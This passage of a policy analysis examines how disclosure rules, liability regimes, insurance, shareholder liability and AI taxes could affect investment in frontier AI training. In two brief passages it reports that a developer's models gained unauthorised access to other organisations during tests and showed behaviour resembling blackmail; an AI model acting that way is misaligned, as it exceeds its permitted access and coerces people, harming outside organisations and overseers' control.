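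The US conflict-minerals rule shows how disclosure can do harm. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups in the east of the country. The law did not ban the minerals, but many buyers avoided Congo altogether because this was easier than tracing each shipment.

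In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared areas that the policy affected to different degrees. They found that armed groups looted civilians more often and moved their fighting towards gold mines, whose output smugglers could still sell easily. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) found that the probability of infant deaths rose by at least 143% in villages near the restricted mines. They attribute this to families losing income from mining and being able to afford less health care.

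The Congolese government may have caused part of this harm when it suspended mining in the region for six months from September 2010, just after the US law passed. Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the suspension from those of the buyers' withdrawal. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence that the rule had achieved its purpose of reducing violence in eastern Congo.

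The rule reduced trade with the people it covered, so disclosure can drive buyers away when they have easy substitutes and checking is expensive. Frontier AI has few substitutes, and investors seem eager to own it. Investors might instead avoid small developers that could not afford elaborate safety reports, which would leave more of the market to the largest companies.

A federal appeals court also struck down part of the rule, holding that the SEC violated companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to declare that their products were not "conflict free". Courts might object similarly to a rule that made developers call their models dangerous, though they would probably object less to one that made them report incidents and test results.

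### Making investors report

In 2015 France passed a law that required its institutional investors to disclose their exposure to climate risks and their policies for reducing it, or explain why they had not. The law, known as Article 173, applied to insurers, pension funds and asset managers but not to banks, and it did not require anyone to sell investments.

In *Showing Off Cleaner Hands*, Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Benoit Nguyen (2021) used records of institutions' individual shares and bonds to compare the French investors covered by the law with French banks and with financial institutions in other euro countries. The covered investors reduced their holdings of fossil-fuel companies by about 40% relative to the others.

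French investors may have sold for reasons other than the law. The Paris climate conference in December 2015, a few weeks before the law took effect, drew attention to their portfolios. Comparing them with French banks helps separate the law's effect from the conference's, because the banks were exposed to the same publicity, but savers may have put less pressure on banks than on funds that invest their money for them. The study also tracked only investors' holdings and did not measure how much the energy companies drilled.

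Even so, 40% is a much larger response than company disclosure has usually produced, probably because the information reaches different people. A prospectus goes to someone who wants to earn a return and can ignore harm to outsiders, while a pension fund's report goes to its members, journalists and campaigners, who may care about that harm. The fund's managers then have to defend the holding publicly and may find it easier to sell. Institutions with reputations to protect were also the ones that avoided the sin stocks in Hong and Kacperczyk's study.

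The effect on a developer's cost of capital would still be small. Suppose investors with 30% of all wealth had to report their AI holdings and cut them by 40%. This is roughly equivalent to a complete boycott by investors with 12% of wealth. If AI companies made up 40% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with other shares, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives:

6% × 0.4 × 0.12/0.88 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.12%

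Required returns would rise by about 12 basis points. As a result, companies would own 0.1% to 0.3% fewer of the chips used in the earlier examples.

The response might also be weaker than in France, where fossil fuels were already unpopular with many savers. More than 360,000 customers of the broker Robinhood and an affiliate asked for shares in Anthropic's offering, according to Hughes. A pension fund that reported a large stake in AI might please its members. Large US money managers already have to list most of their US-traded shares every quarter, so Anthropic's institutional owners will soon be public. The French law also required investors to explain a policy on their holdings, and that may be what made them uncomfortable.

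### Letting a regulator refuse an offer

State regulators in the US used merit review for most of the twentieth century. When Apple went public in December 1980, Massachusetts barred the sale of its shares to residents because it considered them too risky. The offering price of $22 valued Apple at about 100 times its yearly profit. Apple sold its shares elsewhere and raised about $100 million. The share price rose by almost a third on the first day.

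Massachusetts had only about 2.5% of the US population, so its refusal could not have deprived Apple of much money. A national regulator would have had far more power. Congress largely ended state review of major companies in 1996, when it barred states from judging the merits of offerings listed on the main exchanges. Massachusetts therefore could not have stopped Anthropic's sale, and the SEC would need a new federal law to judge offerings on their merits.

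Merit review was also designed to protect buyers. State regulators asked whether the price was fair, whether insiders had bought their shares too cheaply, and whether new shareholders would have proper voting rights. Under such rules, Anthropic's founders might have had to justify the special share that gives them a majority, but not the danger of their models. A regulator concerned with public safety would need a different test and technical experts to apply it.

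A law that protects investors may increase investment. Kansas introduced merit review in 1911, and nearly every other state had passed some form of securities law by the early 1930s. *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy and Performance* (Agrawal, 2013) uses the differences in timing to compare companies in states that had a law with companies in states that did not yet have one. After a state passed its law, companies there sold more shares, paid higher dividends and grew larger. Investors were apparently more willing to buy shares once they had less reason to fear fraud.

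Some of the laws relied more on licensing brokers or punishing fraud than on reviewing each offer, so Agrawal's result does not isolate the effect of merit review. Investors in Anthropic already have modern protections, and adding more would probably reassure them less than the first laws reassured investors a century ago.

China offers some evidence on the effects of blocking share offerings altogether. It has several times suspended all new listings for months, mainly to support share prices, so companies had to wait even after the regulator had approved their offerings. Lin William Cong and Sabrina Howell (2021), in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, found that the delayed companies innovated less, as measured by their patents, during the wait and for years after they listed.

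Blocking a sale can slow research when a company is counting on the money. Anthropic could have relied on its reserves for some time, so blocking its sale would have done less harm than blocking a sale by a developer with little cash.

### Lawsuits over disclosure

US law allows people who bought shares in a public offering to sue if the prospectus contained a false statement or left out a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover the fall in the share price, measured from the price they paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. If Anthropic had hidden a serious incident and its shares fell from $83 to $50 when the truth came out, the buyers of 980 million shares could claim up to $33 each, or about $32 billion, minus whatever part of the fall had other causes.

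Adding a warning costs a company almost nothing compared with a lawsuit from its investors, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. A long risk section therefore protects the company against such lawsuits, and its length doesn't reliably show how worried the managers are.

The protection is weaker when a company describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of users' data as hypothetical when it knew a company had already misused the data. Anthropic had a similar reason to report its models' unauthorised access. Press accounts disagree about another passage in its prospectus. Mills reports that Anthropic's models have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail, while IBTimes UK interprets the warning as applying only to future systems. If investors sued over such behaviour,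 the exact wording could matter a good deal.

These lawsuits compensate shareholders but not people injured by a model. Warning investors about a risk in a prospectus protects a developer from its shareholders, but it could also make it easier for injured people to sue, because they could use the warning as evidence. In a negligence claim, they would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. Anthropic's lawyers would struggle to argue that a cyberattack by one of its models was unforeseeable after the company had warned investors about one.

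## Whether liability for harm deters investors

If a developer had to pay for the harm its models caused, investors would have a financial reason to care about dangers to other people. But limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and a bankrupt company can pay victims only what it has.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm in the coming year. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $10 billion, because their shares cannot fall below zero. If the company spent $30 billion to remove the danger, everyone else would gain far more than that, but the owners would be at least $20 billion worse off.

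A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Even very large companies can be judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the US $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash reserves could cover a disaster like Katrina but not a pandemic.

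The cap on losses also limits the effect on investment. Investors who face a 1% chance each year of losing everything will want a return about one percentage point higher. By the earlier calculation, the developer would then own 0.7% to 2.9% fewer chips. If investors had to bear the whole $100 billion, they would want a return about ten points higher, and the developer would own 7% to 29% fewer chips, assuming that the danger grows in proportion to the number of chips.

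The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that limited liability causes too much investment in dangerous industries. A business can be worth owning even if it does more harm than good, as long as other people suffer most of the harm. Borrowing makes the problem worse, because lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid before injured people, and other lenders share what remains with the injured. When a developer leases its chips from a company that Apollo finances, victims can't seize the chips at all.

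Critics reply that lawsuits rarely bankrupt listed companies. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that victims often settle for less than a company is worth, because they could not collect more anyway. They also note that asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven major companies between 1982 and when they wrote. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion into a trust for its victims. The trust ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

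### Strict liability and near misses

Most people injured by an AI model would currently have to prove that someone was negligent. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Product liability is sometimes stricter, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that US courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would define frontier models as products.

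The institute's bill on catastrophic harm, which Tsalidis drafted, goes further by declaring frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else modified the model. It could not use contracts to pass the cost on to its customers.

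Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it doesn't give the company more money to pay them, and the bill does not require developers to buy insurance. The bill's supporters can answer that many disasters would cost less than a large developer is worth. If a cyberattack did $20 billion of damage, for example, Anthropic could pay in full, and strict liability would give it a strong reason to prevent the attack.

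Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages for near misses to deal with harm that a company couldn't afford to pay for. In the example above, the owners don't pay for $90 billion of the expected harm. If the company has a 50% chance each year of a near miss that reveals the same danger, a court could cover that amount by charging it $180 billion each time. If the chance is only 5%, the charge would have to be $1.8 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. For the charges to cover the full amount in this example, near misses must be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

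Developers might respond by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil replies in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts should charge developers extra only when the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

Courts could not easily adopt this method on their own. US law normally reserves punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. An award of $180 billion for an accident that did $100 million of damage would be 1,800 times the compensation. But in an earlier case, the court had allowed judges to consider harm that could have resulted.

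### Other developers and insurers

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. A formula based on factors such as compute and AI revenue would set each developer's share, so the riskier ones would pay more. The idea comes from the guaranty funds that US insurers use to cover a failed competitor's customers. Developers would have a reason to inspect one another, share safety research and agree on common standards. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

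Friedman argues that making rival developers pay for part of the damage should not encourage a company to take more risks, because the rivals would pay only after the company had used up its own money. Its owners would still lose everything. Today the victims bear the remaining cost, and they have much less power than rival developers to demand precautions. But the scheme does not increase what a reckless company's owners stand to lose, so it would work only if the other developers could find out what the company was doing and make it stop.

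Weil's version of compulsory insurance would require a developer to buy a policy before training or releasing an advanced model, with more cover required for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer that doubted the developer's precautions could charge more or refuse cover. This could restrain managers who underestimate the danger, because they would have to convince an outside company that shares the losses but not the profits.

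No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, however. The US property and casualty insurance industry has only about $1 trillion of capital to absorb unexpected losses, and it needs that for storms, fires and car accidents. A law that required full cover would amount to a ban. One that required $100 billion of cover would leave almost all the extreme harm uninsured, though the insurer would still have a reason to examine the developer's work. Insurers also have little data for setting prices. In late 2025 several US insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies.

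*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document their safety work more thoroughly, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation and health care. These records could help insurers set prices and courts decide who was at fault.

### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman would remove limited liability for injuries, though not for ordinary debts. Each shareholder would owe part of the unpaid damages, in proportion to their stake in the company. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million.

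The rule must also prevent shareholders from selling to someone with no money as soon as an accident happens. Liability would therefore fall on whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved, whichever came first. Later buyers would owe nothing for that accident, so the shares could keep trading.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that unpaid damages would rarely be more than five times a listed company's value. If they were five times its value, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe another $25,000. In the AI example, the unpaid damages are nine times the company's value, so the same investor would owe $45,000. The investor's other $95,000 might also have lost much of its value, because $10 trillion of damage would hurt many companies at once.

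The rule would affect a developer's largest backers most. If Anthropic left $9 trillion of damages unpaid, Amazon would owe about $1.3 trillion for its 14.7% stake. Facing that risk, Amazon might demand much stronger precautions or sell its stake.

The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected that the shares would move to investors from whom US courts could not collect, especially foreigners. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* that Congress could require about 60% of the shareholders in a dangerous industry to be US residents, institutions with large US assets, or investors from countries that enforce US judgments. Heavily insured companies could be exempt. For AI, such a rule would restrict the foreign state funds that have helped finance developers, so it would act partly as a limit on investment.

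Collecting from so many people is also difficult. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, notes that one large company's failure might require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. He would place unlimited liability only on the people and companies that control a business, an idea he takes from the law professor Nina Mendelson. Passive shareholders would keep their limited liability. Foreign controllers would have to accept the authority of US courts before doing business in the country.

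LoPucki's rule would work best against a rich parent company that puts dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. It would be less effective at Anthropic, whose controlling founders could pay only a small part of a very large claim. The founders might become more careful, but most other investors, including pension funds and index funds, would have little new reason to avoid investing.

The table shows how much money each rule would make available in the $10 trillion example, if the victims won their case.

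| Rule | Most that victims could collect | Expected payment at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or strict liability, company alone | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Company with $100 billion of insurance | $1.1 trillion | $11 billion |
| Controller liability, controllers with $200 billion of other wealth | $1.2 trillion | $12 billion |
| Shared liability with four other developers worth $1 trillion each | $5 trillion | $50 billion |
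| Liability in proportion to shares, if every shareholder can pay | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

Only the last rule makes the company's investors face the whole cost, and only if they could pay that much after such a disaster, which is unlikely.

### When companies leave the market

Liability has sometimes driven companies out of a business. Starting in the early 1980s, many American parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. They filed more than 250 lawsuits in 1986, up from a handful a year in the late 1970s. In 1984 two of the three main suppliers stopped selling the vaccine, one temporarily, and health officials told doctors to postpone booster doses. By 1986 the third supplier, Lederle, charged $11.40 a dose and attributed about $8 of that to liability costs.

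Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must now apply to a compensation program before they can sue. The program is funded by a tax on each dose and doesn't require proof of fault. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied this law and two other policies that made particular vaccines more profitable. The three policies together were associated with about 2.5 times as many new clinical trials for those vaccines.

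The vaccine makers had little to lose by leaving, because they earned only a small profit on each dose and most had other drugs to sell. They also could not prevent many of the claims by being more careful, since later research found little evidence that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. A frontier developer has much larger potential profits and often no other business, so it would probably tolerate much more liability before leaving.

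The makers of light aircraft also blamed lawsuits for their decline. US manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its piston-engined models in 1986. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, but the industry delivered only about 2,800 planes in 2000.

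Lawsuits can therefore explain only part of the fall. Fuel and credit had also become more expensive, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes. Protecting manufacturers did not make flying more dangerous, either. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane was less likely to crash once it was old enough for its maker to be exempt from liability, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. People injured by someone else's AI model usually could not protect themselves in this way.

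Suppliers may leave a market sooner than manufacturers. In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. Afterwards, several large chemical companies restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that the increase in suppliers' liability greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting of polymers.

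DuPont could stop supplying implant makers without losing much revenue, but Nvidia could not give up AI developers because it makes most of its money from AI chips. A rule that made suppliers liable might instead drive away those with only a small financial interest in AI, such as a general insurer, a data company or a bank. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not have this effect, because it exempts infrastructure providers and lenders.

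A company may also stay in a market but release fewer products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo compared lawsuits against leading medical device makers with the companies' new products. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other companies selling the same kind of device became less likely to introduce new ones. The effect did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not slow their patenting.

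If AI developers reacted similarly, liability would delay releases more than it slowed research. Customers would be safer for a time, but a developer could keep training stronger models and using them internally. Internal models can cause harm too, as Anthropic's did when they gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The institute's bill covers such harm because it applies to training as well as release, but a developer would have less reason to be careful if it thought outsiders were unlikely to trace the damage back to it.

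### When lenders and shareholders are liable

Lenders reacted quickly to a 1990 US court ruling on liability for toxic waste. In that case, Fleet Factors had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt and left toxic waste behind. A federal appeals court held that a lender could have to pay to clean up a borrower's waste if it was involved enough in the borrower's finances that it could influence how the waste was handled. In an American Bankers Association survey soon afterwards, about 63% of community banks said they had rejected loan applications because of possible environmental liability, and about 46% said they had stopped lending to certain kinds of business.

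The association was campaigning against the ruling, and its survey did not show how many of the rejected borrowers found money elsewhere. Even so, the reported withdrawal is much larger than any effect of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. A lender earns a fixed rate of interest however well the borrower does. If a bank lends $1 million at 9% and might have to pay $5 million for a clean-up, even a small chance of liability can cancel its profit. A shareholder in a fast-growing AI company might accept the same risk because the possible gains are much larger.

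The ruling also gave lenders a reason not to supervise their borrowers, since supervision could be evidence of influence. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that do not actually take part in managing a property. The Future of Life Institute's bill could cause a similar problem, because an investor who wanted safer models would have to avoid the day-to-day authority that makes investors liable.

California provides the best test of making shareholders liable. Until 1929, shareholders in its corporations were personally responsible for a proportionate share of corporate debts, much as Hansmann and Kraakman recommend for injuries. The state completed the change to limited liability by 1931. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2003) found no evidence that the change affected share prices. An earlier draft, *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein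 2000), found at best weak evidence that the change affected how many companies were formed.

California's experience suggests that a stock market can work without limited liability. American Express shares also traded actively under a similar rule until the 1960s. But Weinstein notes that lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a major company were unknown in California at the time. Limited liability mainly freed shareholders from responsibility for ordinary debts, and lenders could make up for that by charging more interest. These share prices therefore do not show what investors would pay for a company that might owe $10 trillion to people it had harmed.

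Bank failures were common when many US states, and the federal government until 1935, imposed double liability on bank shareholders. If a bank failed, an investor who had originally paid in $1,000 could owe up to another $1,000. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn 2015) found that banks with double liability had fewer, larger shareholders than banks with limited liability, but their shares were about as easy to trade. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson) compared states around the time of the New Deal and found that banks with limited liability borrowed more and took more risk.

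Extra liability with a known limit can therefore make companies more cautious without scaring investors away. In the example, a similar rule for AI would double the owners' maximum loss from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. That would still leave $8 trillion unpaid, but a limited claim would be much easier to collect than an unlimited one, and small investors could calculate the most they might owe.

### When companies avoid liability

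Companies sometimes respond to liability by moving dangerous work into a business with little money. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied US industries that exposed workers or the public to long-term hazards. Hansmann and Kraakman report that between 1967 and 1980, noticeably more small companies formed in these industries than the general trend would predict. Ringleb and Wiggins did not establish how many were subsidiaries of larger companies, but lawsuits were a growing threat and a small company could escape them by closing.

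Large companies also tried to limit their liability. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, so that it would not be responsible for their spills. The tobacco company Philip Morris created a holding company partly to protect each of its businesses from the others' liabilities.

A frontier developer would find it harder than an oil carrier or waste handler to divide itself into small companies, because a small company cannot afford a leading training run. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that limited liability may even make some companies too large, if their main danger is a rare disaster costing far more than they are worth. A developer would more likely avoid liability through a thinly funded affiliate that releases the riskiest products under licence. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers this case by making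 the original developer liable too, along with any company that controls the developer through day-to-day authority over its models.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured what happens when a parent company gains protection from its subsidiary's liabilities. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' environmental clean-up costs. Some courts had already followed a similar rule, so Akey and Appel could compare factories whose legal position changed with those for which it changed little. The affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. They did not appear to produce more, but they invested less in equipment to reduce pollution.

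The result suggests that liability can reduce harm without much effect on a company's output. A factory, for example, can install a filter and keep producing. The effect on AI developers depends on whether they have a comparable precaution. If stronger security or better testing removes most of the danger, liability should lead developers to pay for it and continue at nearly the same pace. If no known precaution works, they can reduce their expected damages only by training or releasing fewer models, so liability would slow them down.

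That is an advantage over a general rise in the cost of capital, which also makes precautions harder to afford. But the advantage depends on the company having enough to lose. A developer close to bankruptcy may prefer a gamble that could save it, because its owners keep the gains and have little to lose if it fails. Akey and Appel also found signs that subsidiaries' response depended on how close they were to insolvency.

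### Limiting liability to attract investment

Governments have also limited liability to persuade companies to invest. In the 1950s, US manufacturers and electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could ruin them. Private insurers together offered only $60 million of cover per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

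That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's total liability to $560 million per accident. In the study's worst case, people who lost property would have received at most 8% of their losses. The industry had said it would not build without protection, and after the act passed, utilities ordered dozens of reactors. But after 1978 US utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades because of high costs, weak demand and public opposition, even though the cap was still in force.

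Since 1975 the industry has paid for most of the cover itself, in a way that resembles Friedman's proposal. Each plant's owner now buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute too, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide a little over $16 billion. Companies have continued to own reactors under this rule, so shared liability can be compatible with investment if each company's share is capped at an amount it can afford.

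Nuclear operators also monitor one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them privately. Their fear that another accident anywhere would lead the government to close their own plants was probably a stronger reason than shared liability. A federal regulator could also punish operators that ignored the institute. Without a regulator to back such inspections, AI developers would have less reason to accept them.

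Illinois legislators have also considered limiting liability for AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these harms include 100 or more deaths or serious injuries and at least $1 billion of property damage.

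A developer could therefore publish its protocol, act negligently and owe nothing for a catastrophe. Investors would face less risk, though the reduction would be small if they already expected bankruptcy to limit their losses. For harms between $1 billion and the value of the company, the Illinois bill would remove a cost that the owners would otherwise pay in full. It would also remove much of their financial reason to take care. The Price-Anderson Act guaranteed victims a pool of money in exchange for limiting liability, but the Illinois bill's synopsis mentions no such pool.

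## Whether taxes on computing power would reduce frontier training

A tax collects money from a developer before any harm occurs, whereas a court can make the developer pay only after its model has caused harm, when the developer may already be bankrupt. But most AI taxes fall at least partly on everyday use of AI, so their effect on training depends on what the government taxes.

Ramzanali's 34 options include taxes on data centres, chips, AI products and employers, but no separate tax on training runs. The table adds one for comparison.

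| What the government taxes | Who pays first | Training or use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre owner or importer | Both |
| Data centres' receipts | Data-centre operator | Both, if the tax covers a company's own use |
| Electricity | Data-centre operator | Both |
| Training runs | Developer | Training |
| Tokens or AI revenue | Developer, which can raise its prices | Mostly use |
| Company shares | Existing shareholders | Neither directly, but selling new shares may cost more |

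A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Developers charge business customers by the token, which makes tokens fairly easy to tax. But Faivre and Cen point out that such a tax misses much of the work of developing new models. Lower sales would eventually leave less money for research, though a developer with large reserves could keep funding it for years.

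### Electricity, receipts and tokens

In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that AI data centres use, according to her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026). She wrote that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", as Fox Business reports in *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. A House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, according to Techstrong.it.

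A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would hardly affect a developer's plans. A $30,000 chip and its share of cooling and other equipment might draw 1.4 kilowatts, which comes to about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. The tax would be $123, about 1.2% of the $10,500 yearly cost of owning the chip. The bill would raise a projected $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. That is about 0.25% of what the hyperscalers plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

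Virginia already taxes the electricity that data centres use. It has charged them 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 1, 2026, but Techstrong.it reports that the state can keep only $600 million a year and must refund the rest to operators. Once the state's data centres together use more than about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, further growth doesn't increase the total tax the industry pays after refunds.

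Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing data centres' gross receipts, which are their revenue before costs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a "low single-digit rate" and states that the plan will not end data-centre development. Equipment installed before 2024 would be exempt, except at the largest companies.

If Google trains a model in its own data centre, nobody pays rent, so there are no receipts to tax. To address this, the staff propose that the government estimate what the data centre should have earned by adding a normal profit to the cost of its equipment, rent, wages and electricity. The government would tax that estimate if it was higher than actual receipts. The rule might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets and to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least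 $2 billion a year. It would therefore cover both Google's own training and the capacity that Anthropic rents.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in the House on August 6, 2026, would tax large AI companies. Each company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure and care.

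Using two bases addresses an objection from critics such as Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank. He told Bloomberg Government, in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, that tokens are hard to define. A developer could, for example, redesign its software so that each token covered twice as much text. One of the sponsors said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that they chose the higher of the two amounts to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". The 2% tax would be higher only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gave many of them away.

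At a 3% rate, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year on its current revenue, less than 1% of its cash after the listing, and it could pass much of the cost on to customers. In *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, published in The American Prospect, Casar wrote that he wants the tax "to slow down job loss" as well as to fund jobs. If unemployment raised the tax rates, businesses would have more reason to keep their staff, but the tax would still have little direct effect on training.

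### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders is more explicit about wanting to slow AI. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down", he said in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a Senate bill, would require AI companies to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owned half of each company. This tax, paid in shares, would apply to companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI services. A company provides AI services if it develops or sells a model that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

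Under the text, after the initial tax, the company would have to give the Treasury an equal number of shares whenever it issued more to investors or employees. This provision matters more for future investment than the initial tax does. Press accounts usually describe the tax as one-time, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026) mentions the provision.

A developer worth $1 trillion might have 10 billion shares at $100 each. If it issues another 10 billion to the Treasury, each share is worth $50 and the original owners hold $500 billion. If the company then needs $100 billion for chips, investors will pay only $45 a share, because they know the Treasury will get a free share for every one they buy. The company sells them 2.22 billion shares and gives the Treasury another 2.22 billion. If the chips are worth what they cost, the company is now worth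 $1.1 trillion. The new investors' stock is worth the $100 billion they paid, but the original owners' stake has fallen to $450 billion.

New investors are therefore no worse off if they expect the rule and bargain for a lower price. The original owners lose $50 billion by raising $100 billion. They would break even only if the chips added $200 billion to the company's value, twice what they cost. For a developer that paid for all its computing power by selling shares, the rule would work much like a 100% tax on computing power.

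The company could avoid this cost by spending borrowed money or retained profits, since neither requires issuing shares. Anthropic could fund itself from its cash for a while, but OpenAI would have to sell shares on poor terms or borrow more. Lenders couldn't count on the new fund to rescue a developer, because the bill forbids it. Investors might also fear that a government that had taken half the company would later take more, and demand a higher return to cover that risk.

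Google would normally have an advantage here, because its search business can pay for its AI research. But the bill requires some companies to separate their AI business from the rest, and would then tax the separated business. If Google had to separate its AI business, that business would lose its main source of money and might need to sell shares too.

The shares would also give the government votes. A seven-member commission would vote the Treasury's half of the stock and appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. Since the Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, Anthropic's founders would probably lose their guaranteed majority. The commission could then press a developer to delay a training run, which would slow it more directly than raising its cost of capital. However, the bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies,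 so it might be unable to slow all the developers together.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of both chambers, but they would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the president could veto it. Faivre and Cen note that tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

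### Ending tax breaks for AI equipment

A government can also raise the price of computing power by removing a tax break. The largest federal one for chips is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of a computer from its taxable profit at once, rather than over the usual several years. Congress made the full deduction permanent in July 2025. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end it for AI data centres, and Wyden's plan would end it for new data centres.

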